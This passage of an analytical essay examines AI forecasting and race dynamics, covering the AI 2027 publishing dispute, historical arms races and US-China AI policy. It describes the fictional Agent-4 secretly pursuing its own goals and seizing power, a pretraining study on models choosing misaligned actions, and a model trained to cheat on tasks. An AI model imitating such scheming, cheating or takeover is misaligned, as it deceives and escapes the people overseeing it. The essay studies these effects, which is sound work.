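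If the 2027 scenario starts with a 30% chance and the programme shifts five percentage points of probability to it from the 2035 scenario, the loss is 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375. The 2027 scenario now has a 35% chance, so cutting its takeover risk by an amount r gains 0.35 × 0.21 × r = 0.0735r. To break even, the programme would have to cut that risk by 0.00375 / 0.0735, or about 5.1 percentage points. This would lower it from 20% to about 15%, a cut of about a quarter.

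| Change to the inputs | Cut in takeover risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 points |
| MacAskill's values, 0.044 and 0.068 | 8.4 points |
| The 2027 scenario starts at 10% | 11.9 points |
| An 80% chance of avoiding takeover in both scenarios | 3.3 points |
| The programme moves one point instead of five | 1.2 points |

Only the values come from Forethought, and Taylor calls several of the numbers behind hers "illegible guesses". The chances of avoiding takeover, the 30% and the five points are illustrative. A starting chance of 30% is probably too high, since Greenblatt's figure is slightly lower even for the end of 2028. If it were 10%, the programme would have to remove more than half of the takeover risk in the 2027 scenario.

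The effect also depends on which later scenario becomes less likely. Taylor's 0.14 for the 2045 scenario is below 0.168 even if takeover is impossible by then, so on her figures a programme that moved probability from 2045 to 2027 would do good even if it didn't improve safety. With MacAskill's values and a 90% chance of avoiding takeover in 2045, the same shift would do slight harm.

A shift of five points is far larger than any effect estimated above for a single fund, researcher or law. For small shifts, each point of probability that moves from 2035 to 2027 requires cutting takeover risk by about 1.2 points. If a charitable fund had bought the $5 billion Anthropic stake and raised the odds of the 2027 scenario by 0.02 to 0.3 points, it would have to use its profits or shareholder influence to cut takeover risk in that scenario by roughly 0.03 to 0.4 points.

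## Deciding whether to publish a forecast of a dangerous scenario

Publishing a forecast of a scenario can change its odds, even if the forecaster never invests in an AI company. Readers may respond to a warning about an AI race by trying to stop the race or by trying to win it, so the warning can make the race less likely or more likely. People argued about this effect after the AI Futures Project released its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

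### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In February 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's AI systems. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works towards its own goals. Safety staff find signs of this, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

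From there the story has two endings. If the committee carries on, AI systems gradually take over running the world and kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If it slows down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and humans stay in control. AI 2027 presents neither ending as a recommendation and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A footnote acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but denies doing so and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

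Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected soon afterwards that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately makes good outcomes less likely. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation about her objection, she argues that the authors' forecasting credentials and smooth story make the future look inevitable, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI. She asks why authors who want to avoid this future say so in a footnote, and why they don't point out where people could change what happens. A friend of hers in AI safety found the scenario depressing, and she doubts that discouraging such people is useful.

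Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied to Huang online. By her account, he agreed that a self-fulfilling prophecy would be bad but didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. He said his team would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and that people would understand these better once they knew where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to intervene privately, because he thought there were "no adults in the room". Huang found this reasonable but thought he probably underrated his influence. She asked why the team hadn't waited to release the forecast and recommendations together.

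Her complaint about missing choices is only partly fair, since the story's outcome depends on a committee's decision and both results are shown. But few readers will ever sit on such a committee, and the story passes over earlier choices that more people could influence. In 2026, for example, OpenBrain has hardly begun to protect its AI systems against foreign governments, which is why China can steal one of them the following year. A security engineer or a legislator could have started work on that problem in 2025, but would have had to notice it in the story without any guidance.

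Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team added the second ending partly to show which decisions mattered and partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics realistic. A reader could take that failure as a reason to despair or as a reason to start work on an international agreement early. The team didn't recommend either response in the scenario itself.

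### Who read it and what they did

Kokotajlo's expectation of limited influence looks doubtful in hindsight. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also mentioned people who have come into AI safety because of the scenario.

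The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had read the paper. He was speaking to Ross Douthat, the New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if China didn't pause too, Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

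Critics take Vance's answer as proof that the scenario led a powerful reader to fear China more than AI. Its defenders reply that American officials had already treated China as a technological rival for years, and that a vice president who hasn't ruled out a pause is a good result for one piece of writing. His answer can't settle the matter because nobody knows what he would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI sped up or slowed down because its staff heard the authors speak.

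Lifland is clearest about the forecast's influence on what people talked about. He thinks the title led many readers to focus on the date more than the team had expected. He is glad that people took early arrival more seriously, but some fixated on 2027 itself or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. He also wanted more good alternative scenarios. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for them, but the entries were less exciting than he had hoped.

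### Evidence from election forecasts

Unlike anecdotes about readers, experiments can isolate the effect of a forecast. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran such experiments with forecasts of American elections. These forecasts commonly give either a candidate's expected share of the vote or the candidate's chance of winning. The two numbers can look very different even when they carry the same information. For example, a candidate who is expected to get 52% of a two-party vote, with a typical error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning.

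In one experiment, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain about who would win than people who saw the vote share, and many confused the two numbers. In another, participants played a game in which they could pay a little money to vote and earned some if their side won. They voted less when the chance of winning was lopsided, but lopsided vote shares had no such effect.

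An election forecast can defeat itself, since supporters of the likely winner may stay at home. A forecast of an AI disaster could also discourage people from acting, but this would make the disaster more likely, because the people most likely to give up are those who wanted to prevent it. Huang's discouraged friend is an example.

The comparison is limited because a voter in the game made one low-stakes choice, whereas someone who reads about an AI race can join a company, lobby for a treaty or do nothing. AI developers also stand to gain from a race, so a forecast that demoralises safety researchers may encourage investors. The experiments are more useful for the narrower point that the form of a forecast can change what people do even when the underlying information is the same.

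### When AI systems read the forecast

Forecasts can also influence AI systems directly. In pretraining, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which can include published forecasts. If that text is full of AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a model may learn that AI systems act this way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. *AI 2027* itself mentions a version of it, noting that science-fiction tropes seem to show up in real AI behaviour.

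Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether discussion of AI in pretraining text affects how a model behaves. They compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

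The researchers then gave each model thousands of short situations and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions drew on articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. Others drew on textbooks, to check whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

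| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had a modest effect that didn't carry over to the textbook questions, while the effect of the good examples was much larger and did carry over. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. But the model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training.

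The gap between 45% and 31% can't be attributed to forecasts alone, because the filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining documents, including stories about evil robots and ordinary discussion of AI. The invented documents, which added about five billion tokens (pieces of words) to pretraining, give a better idea of scale. A scenario of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that amount, which produced an increase of only six points on the article questions. Articles and arguments about a famous scenario add to its total, but it would take a great many of them to reach five billion tokens.

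This reassurance is weaker for text added late in pretraining. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers added the invented documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, using about a tenth as much text. The effect before post-training was larger than when they spread the documents throughout, and some late additions of bad examples left the models worse behaved even after post-training. Developers choose the text for this late stage carefully, so a forecast picked for its quality could affect a model more than its length suggests.

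These models were far less capable than the leading ones, and choosing between two written answers is very different from carrying out a long task. The researchers trained each version only once and left out several post-training methods that leading companies use. The results show that text about AI can shift a model's choices, but not how large the effect would be in a system like Agent-4.

The forecasters had answered this worry before the experiment, in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. They argued that post-training matters more than pretraining and will matter even more as companies train AI on long, difficult tasks. They cited Hu (2025), an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model, Claude, became more likely to cheat on a difficult task after training on fake documents that described it as a habitual cheat. Post-training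 aimed at its behaviour removed most of this effect. They also called their own writing "a drop in the ocean" and pointed out that developers could leave misalignment stories out of the training data.

Tice and colleagues' results support some of this answer. A single scenario is a tiny share of the training text, and the harm from extra bad examples didn't survive post-training when the researchers spread them throughout that text. The forecasters also predicted that if bad stories could make AI worse, good stories could make it better, and the experiment found a large effect of this kind. But the gap between 34% and 9% after identical post-training suggests that pretraining matters more than the forecasters thought, at least in small models with fairly simple post-training.

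The forecasters mention an exception to their argument. If a scenario proves very accurate, a future AI might recognise itself in it, and the scenario would then influence that AI more than one story among millions normally would. One expert they consulted worried more about research papers that describe a named model's misbehaviour, because later versions might identify with that model.

### What silence costs

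Forecasters have to weigh the harm that publishing might do against the harm of withholding the forecast. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so a small nonprofit's silence would not have kept the idea from the companies best placed to race. It would have denied a detailed account of the dangers to legislators, journalists and the public, who have less reason to want a race and less access to inside information. The case for publishing is weaker when a forecast contains a new technical shortcut, because the companies could use it.

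Preparation also takes time. *AI 2027* came out about 32 months before its story reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project published the team's full recommendations, *AI 2040*, about 15 months later, in July 2026. Holding the scenario back until then, as Huang suggested, would have used up nearly half of the available time if the scenario had been right. A shorter list of remedies would have needed a much shorter delay. The scenario linked to an opinion piece previewing some of the team's recommendations, and later in 2025 the team published a post called "What you can do about AI 2027" and another on early policy priorities for the United States.

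Instead of publishing, a forecaster could brief officials privately. This avoids alarming a foreign rival, which matters if fear alone could start a race. But it leaves the decision to a few people whom outsiders can't correct, and an official who hears only about the danger of falling behind may react just as badly. The AI Futures Project ranks being correct first, explaining its ideas to a wide audience second and reaching specific powerful groups third, although its members also talk to people in government. In its scenario, AI 2027, the public and most of Congress learn of the danger only from a leak, when the company already depends on Agent-4, its AI system.

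Honesty is another reason to publish. People who may die in an AI takeover have a strong claim to hear from those who think it likely. Forecasters who hide or distort their estimates to get a better reaction will also find it hard to persuade anyone later, including when they have good news. Forecasters can honestly delay publishing a number for a short time to add context or remedies, but it would be dishonest to announce 2035 when they believe 2028.

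In the earlier example, the hard scenario had a 30% chance and a value of 20, while the alternative had a value of 70. Suppose a published forecast helps people prepare, raising the hard scenario's value from 20 to 21, and readers' reactions either raise or lower its chance by one percentage point. Publishing then does good on average unless the author thinks it more than about 80% likely that reactions will raise the chance. If reactions would move the chance by five points, that limit falls to about 56%.

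An influential author therefore has to care more about whether readers' reactions will make the scenario more or less likely, because the benefit of preparation no longer outweighs the harm from a likely mistake. This is why the disagreement between Huang and Kokotajlo about Kokotajlo's influence matters. An unknown blogger can publish a warning mainly for what it teaches people, but an author whom the vice president reads should first work out what the vice president is likely to do with it.

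A warning that works can look like a bad forecast afterwards, as with the disease forecast that prompted public health measures. *AI 2027* invited bets on its predictions, and in one of the first, its team wins $100 if AI reaches the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Such sums won't tempt anyone to speed up AI, but an organisation whose reputation depends on its predictions has a reason to want them to come true. The team also asked for bets on what will happen if AI starts to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028. These avoid much of the problem because an author can win one without having any stake in whether the rapid improvement happens.

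### Choices that alter the effect

The simplest thing to change in *AI 2027* would have been the date in its title. The team described 2027 as their mode, the single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explains that the team kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and would be annoying to change. The team noted the difference in the first footnote and added a clearer note near the top in November 2025.

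The mode and median differ because a story that takes the most likely step at each point leaves out most delays. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer who includes only likely events will leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praises the scenario but wishes it had carried a more visible warning that it would probably seem too fast in hindsight.

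A full distribution would show a reader the chance of having ten or twenty years, which affects whether slower work is worthwhile. Harms argues that some people should plan for a world where AI goes slowly, because there is a decent chance of having decades. But Huang complains that error bars wide enough to cover the whole chart leave the reader wondering why the authors drew any particular line. An author can address both concerns by giving a few probabilities, such as the chance of superintelligence by 2028, 2032 and 2040, before telling one story in detail.

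Even a full distribution doesn't tell readers what they could change. For that, they need separate forecasts for different choices. *AI 2040* comes close to providing them. In its story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and it estimates that without their action superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. It calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. A policymaker who doubts that the governments would cooperate can still see the estimate of how long cooperation would delay superintelligence.

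Presenting several scenarios side by side can also make the future look less settled. The European think tank CFG maps five, from a slowdown in progress to AI that automates its own improvement, and identifies key decisions for policymakers. CFG's *AI Preparedness* adds twenty policy options and warns governments against betting heavily on a single outcome. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies. This format suits officials who already have a policy to test, but it may be less good at persuading people that a danger is real. Lifland considers that a strength of a single concrete story.

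Authors should also state which of a scenario's assumptions people could change. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the story, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Readers who accept this may conclude that the only hope is for one well-aligned AI to win the race. Buterin thinks people can make the world harder to conquer, for instance with better detection of new viruses and more secure software. He may be too optimistic about how fast they could do it, but if *AI 2027* had presented weak defences as something people could change, readers would have had something to work on besides winning the race.

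An author can ask developers to exclude the forecast from training data while keeping it available to human readers. An author can also write AI characters who consider a harmful act and decide against it, as in many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor an AI's reasoning deserve more caution, because a model trained on them may be better able to tell when it is being monitored.

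## What past arms races show about acting on a feared rival

Twice in the twentieth century, American experts warned that a hostile dictatorship was ahead in a decisive new weapon, and the United States rushed to catch up. Both times the rival was doing far less than the experts feared. In the 1940s the weapon was the atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s it was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents.

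Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) tells the two stories as a warning to people who work on AI. Belfield argues that each "sprint" mainly hastened the arrival of a dangerous weapon. He worries that AI experts will one day back a crash project against a rival that isn't racing.

### The bomb that Germany didn't build

In December 1938 scientists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, saw that this might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about such bombs and German research. Belfield describes the letter as a call for the Manhattan Project, the later American bomb programme. But according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, Szilard only asked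 for someone to keep the government in touch with physicists and help fund their work.

Belfield seems to overrate the influence of the scientists' warning about Germany, which achieved little in its first two years. The US government's first grant was $6,000, and by November 1941 it had spent about $300,000. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, when the United States was close to entering the war. By then two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out how a bomb could function.

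By the summer of 1942 the project's leaders believed they were losing. One of them, Arthur Compton, wrote on 22 June that he didn't see how they could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something. Houghton considers this fear reasonable. Germany had discovered fission, held uranium mines and captured Europe's only working plant for heavy water, a material useful in nuclear reactors. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 and gone home. Szilard had also heard a rumour that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction.

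That same month, Germany's munitions minister, Albert Speer, gave up on an atomic bomb and turned to rockets. The army had already handed the uranium research back to civilians because it wouldn't produce a weapon in time for the war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never even started a bomb programme, because its scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and officials therefore had no basis for a decision. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists did what they could with their resources, but he agrees that the state never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, so the danger was small but real.

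Some evidence of Germany's weakness was available at the time. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read them for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs surveyed the latest papers and were again not very alarmed. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, adds that British intelligence knew by that summer that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, which suggested small experiments, but didn't tell the Americans. None of this was proof, and Fuchs warned that a published paper could be a deception.

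General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence in 1943. A little over a year later, his team found strong evidence that Germany wouldn't have a bomb before the war ended. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner and later a whistleblower, as saying that no other scientist did so, and that Rotblat didn't give his reasons because he was threatened with deportation. Popp and colleagues attribute the decision to continue the project to its enormous momentum. The United States was also still at war with Japan.

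Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. In its peak year it cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He suggests that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

The costs Popp and colleagues report give some reason to doubt the full decade. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, while Hanford's plutonium works and the Los Alamos laboratory together cost about $460 million. A peacetime government could have spent much less by building only plutonium bombs, although nobody knew in 1942 which method would work.

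### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A panel of American advisers led by H. Rowan Gaither had been studying civil defence. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Gaither told President Eisenhower on 4 November that American bombers would be highly vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs by 1959. If a surprise attack destroyed the bombers on the ground, the United States might be unable to retaliate. A declassified record in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents shows that the panel wanted the United States to have 600 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Defense Department planned for 130.

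The CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* found that, with a few exceptions, the panel's report contained nothing significant about Soviet capabilities that the agency hadn't told a Senate subcommittee that month. So although the report seemed to confirm what intelligence officials were saying, anyone who counted the two warnings as independent evidence was probably counting much of the same intelligence twice.

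In December 1957 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready as early as mid-1960. They later lowered their forecasts, but not by nearly enough. The table compares their February 1960 projections with the actual numbers of launchers, as given in Bird and Bird's CIA study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
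|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Projected by most agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Projected by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Belfield is right that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs in 1961, but official records don't support all the details. Following Ellsberg, Belfield says that an official estimate of June 1961 revealed only four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. A memorandum published by the US State Department shows that the June estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force maintained that the number was about 50. The figure of four in the table comes from later analysis.

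The analysts had little evidence because the Soviet Union was secretive, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have. They also made a mistake in reasoning. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that they refused to treat the failure to find missile sites as evidence that there were none.

Finding no launch sites in the photographs should have counted as evidence against a large missile force. Suppose a force of 200 launchers needs 25 sites, scattered at random over the likely areas, and photographs cover a tenth of those areas. The chance of missing every site is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. For a force of 24 launchers on three sites, the chance is 73%. Finding nothing therefore raises the odds of the small force relative to the large one about tenfold. This assumes that analysts could recognise a site in a photograph, but they didn't positively identify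 an ICBM site outside the test range until 1961.

Belfield estimates that fear of a missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. That estimate is more plausible for the size of the force than for the development of the missile itself. The United States had already tried and failed to test an ICBM in June 1957, before the Soviet success and the Gaither Report. After Sputnik, according to Bird and Bird, it began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

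### How defence can provoke a rival

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer, its rival feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less safe. John Herz described it in 1950, and in 1978 Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. It can happen even if neither state wants a war or an arms race, just as each developer in the earlier game can start racing simply because it expects the other to.

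ICBMs fit Jervis's description well. An American missile intended for retaliation could also destroy Soviet missiles before they launched. Sheltering bombers or hardening missile bases protects them from a surprise attack while threatening the other side less. These measures are also useful if the rival turns out to be weak, because they are less likely to start a race.

The Manhattan Project couldn't have provoked Germany in this way, because Hitler didn't know about it. It did help make a competitor of the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In Belfield's view, the Soviet Union could test its own bomb in August 1949, only four years after the war, because its spies had stolen so much from the project. But according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin had known about British bomb research since September 1941, so he might have wanted a bomb even without the American project.

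The missile build-up is closer to a true security dilemma. In March 1963 the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders weren't trying to match American numbers but were far from willing to accept inferiority. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified document released by The Black Vault.

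The American sprint can't explain all of that growth. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet engineers had probably begun urgent work on a better ICBM in about 1958, before the United States deployed any. American analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs. They also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe. The Soviet Union was a real rival, but it was building a different force from the one the Americans expected. The sprint may have enlarged or sped up the later Soviet build-up without starting it.

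Holding back doesn't always reassure a rival either. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield gives this as another example of a mistaken race. The case suggests that restraint may not prevent a race if the other side can't check it or doesn't believe what it finds.

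### When a sprint can be right

A decision to sprint can be reasonable even if the rival turns out not to be racing. Christian, a reader commenting on Belfield's essay, argues that the Manhattan Project was justified at the time because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. But he complains that better information could have changed the decision, and that the build-up continued even after the information arrived.

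Both judgments can be correct, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an unnecessary sprint does one unit of harm by bringing a dangerous weapon forward, and holding back while a rival sprints does ten. If q is the chance that the rival is sprinting, the expected harm is 10q from holding back and 1 − q from sprinting. Sprinting is better if q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

If there is a 30% chance that the fear of a rival is correct, holding back has an expected loss of 3 and sprinting 0.7, so a planner should start sprinting. Finding out the truth first would avoid even the 0.7 loss. If later evidence lowers the chance to 1% and most of the harm still lies ahead, stopping has an expected loss of 0.1 and continuing 0.99. The planner should then stop, even though starting was right.

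Belfield imagines AI experts calling for a sprint because they see more than a 10% chance that an opponent will win the race. With these numbers, they might be right. But a hasty AI project could end in an AI takeover, whoever runs it. If an unnecessary sprint is as harmful as losing to a rival who really is sprinting, the chance that the rival is sprinting has to exceed 50% to justify sprinting. People who disagree about whether to sprint may therefore agree on how likely the rival is to be sprinting but disagree about how dangerous their own project would be.

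The calculation also assumes that the decision doesn't affect q. That was reasonable for Germany, which didn't know about the American project, but not for a rival who is watching and may start sprinting in response.

Underestimating a rival can also lead to a rushed response. After 1945 the United States dismantled much of its atomic intelligence service, and its experts thought the Soviet Union couldn't have a bomb before 1953. Houghton describes how these reassuring guesses then made collecting better evidence seem less urgent. When the Soviet test came almost four years early, it shocked Washington. The American government soon decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, despite opposition from several leading physicists.

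Belfield concedes that he chose his cases as cautionary tales and that they don't show whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that some sprints are justified and recommends gathering intelligence vigorously.

### Checking for a race before joining it

Belfield concludes that people should make sure they are really in a race, be wary when others insist on secrecy, and remember that a sprint depends on experts, who can refuse to take part. The history suggests applying these lessons by asking what evidence of the rival's programme was obtainable, who had it, and who acted without it.

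| Period | Evidence | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | German physicists were still publishing widely | Peierls and Fuchs | American leaders believed they were behind and sped up |
| Late 1944 | Germany wouldn't have a bomb in time | Groves and some scientists | The project continued, and Rotblat left |
| 1945–1949 | Little reliable information on the Soviet bomb | Nobody in Washington | Experts assumed they had years to spare |
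| Spring 1960 | Analysts had found no working ICBM site outside the test range | The intelligence agencies | The Air Force raised its forecasts |

In 1942 decision-makers lacked evidence that others had already gathered. By 1960 the agencies had many signs that their forecasts were wrong. The Soviet Union had tested fewer missiles than they expected. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of one. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a bigger missile budget, concluded that everyone was overlooking the evidence.

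Secrecy made such errors harder to correct. The Air Force kept its own list of suspected missile sites, and a committee had to demand it before other agencies could check it. Bird and Bird show that the official estimates included the Army's and Navy's lower forecasts alongside the Air Force's higher ones, so Belfield goes too far when he says that officials sidelined the two services' doubts. Even the lower forecasts were too high, but a reader could see that the experts disagreed.

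For AI, Belfield suggests watching where rivals build and use computing power, how much their governments spend, and whether their best researchers stop publishing. A halt in publishing is a weaker sign than it was in the 1940s, because AI companies also keep results secret for commercial reasons. A very large data centre is harder to hide, but finding one shows only that a rival could race, not whether it intends to or is giving up safety for speed.

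Experts have the most influence before a sprint begins, because a project that employs thousands of people is hard to stop. An engineer who joins an AI project to beat a rival could decide at the start what evidence would be a reason to leave, and ask who in the project would be free to share it. Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and another commenter on Belfield's essay points out that they stayed even though they could have learned what he knew.

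## Judging whether US race planning has helped to create a race with China

Nobody can yet compare American fears about Chinese AI with what China is actually doing, as historians can for German and Soviet weapons. American officials and companies have warned of an AI race with China since 2017, and used those warnings to argue for export controls, military spending and lighter regulation. If China is racing, it may have intended to all along, it may be reacting to American policy, or companies seeking profits in both countries may be drawing their governments into a race.

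### How the race entered American policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer recounts that American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

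Other companies found the race useful too. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they argued for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

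In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States wasn't ready for Chinese competition. It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. WIRED traced the key work on these controls to a few people with overlapping careers. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some of the others had worked at a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that tries to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. So both people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell AI helped bring the race with China into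 US policy.

The controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT. After the release, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Altman had warned of a similar Chinese project in 2017.

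President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. That is racing in the strict sense, since it gives up caution for speed because of a rival.

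Much of this history comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on the same research. The researchers trace how technology companies used the story of a race to argue for the policies they wanted. This method can show who made a claim, when they made it and what they stood to gain. It also shows that people used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted tighter chip controls so that China couldn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

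Tracing speeches, donations and careers can't show what officials would have done without the lobbying, because a commission full of industry insiders may recommend something that officials already wanted. Research on American lobbying also can't show what Chinese leaders intended, which would require evidence from China. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but its account of that funder's influence isn't flattering.

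### Was China racing?

*Against racing to AGI* counts a country as racing only if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before others do. Wanting a strong AI industry isn't enough. By this standard, China's official plans look mild. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use at once, rather than to a weapon that only the first country to build it would have.

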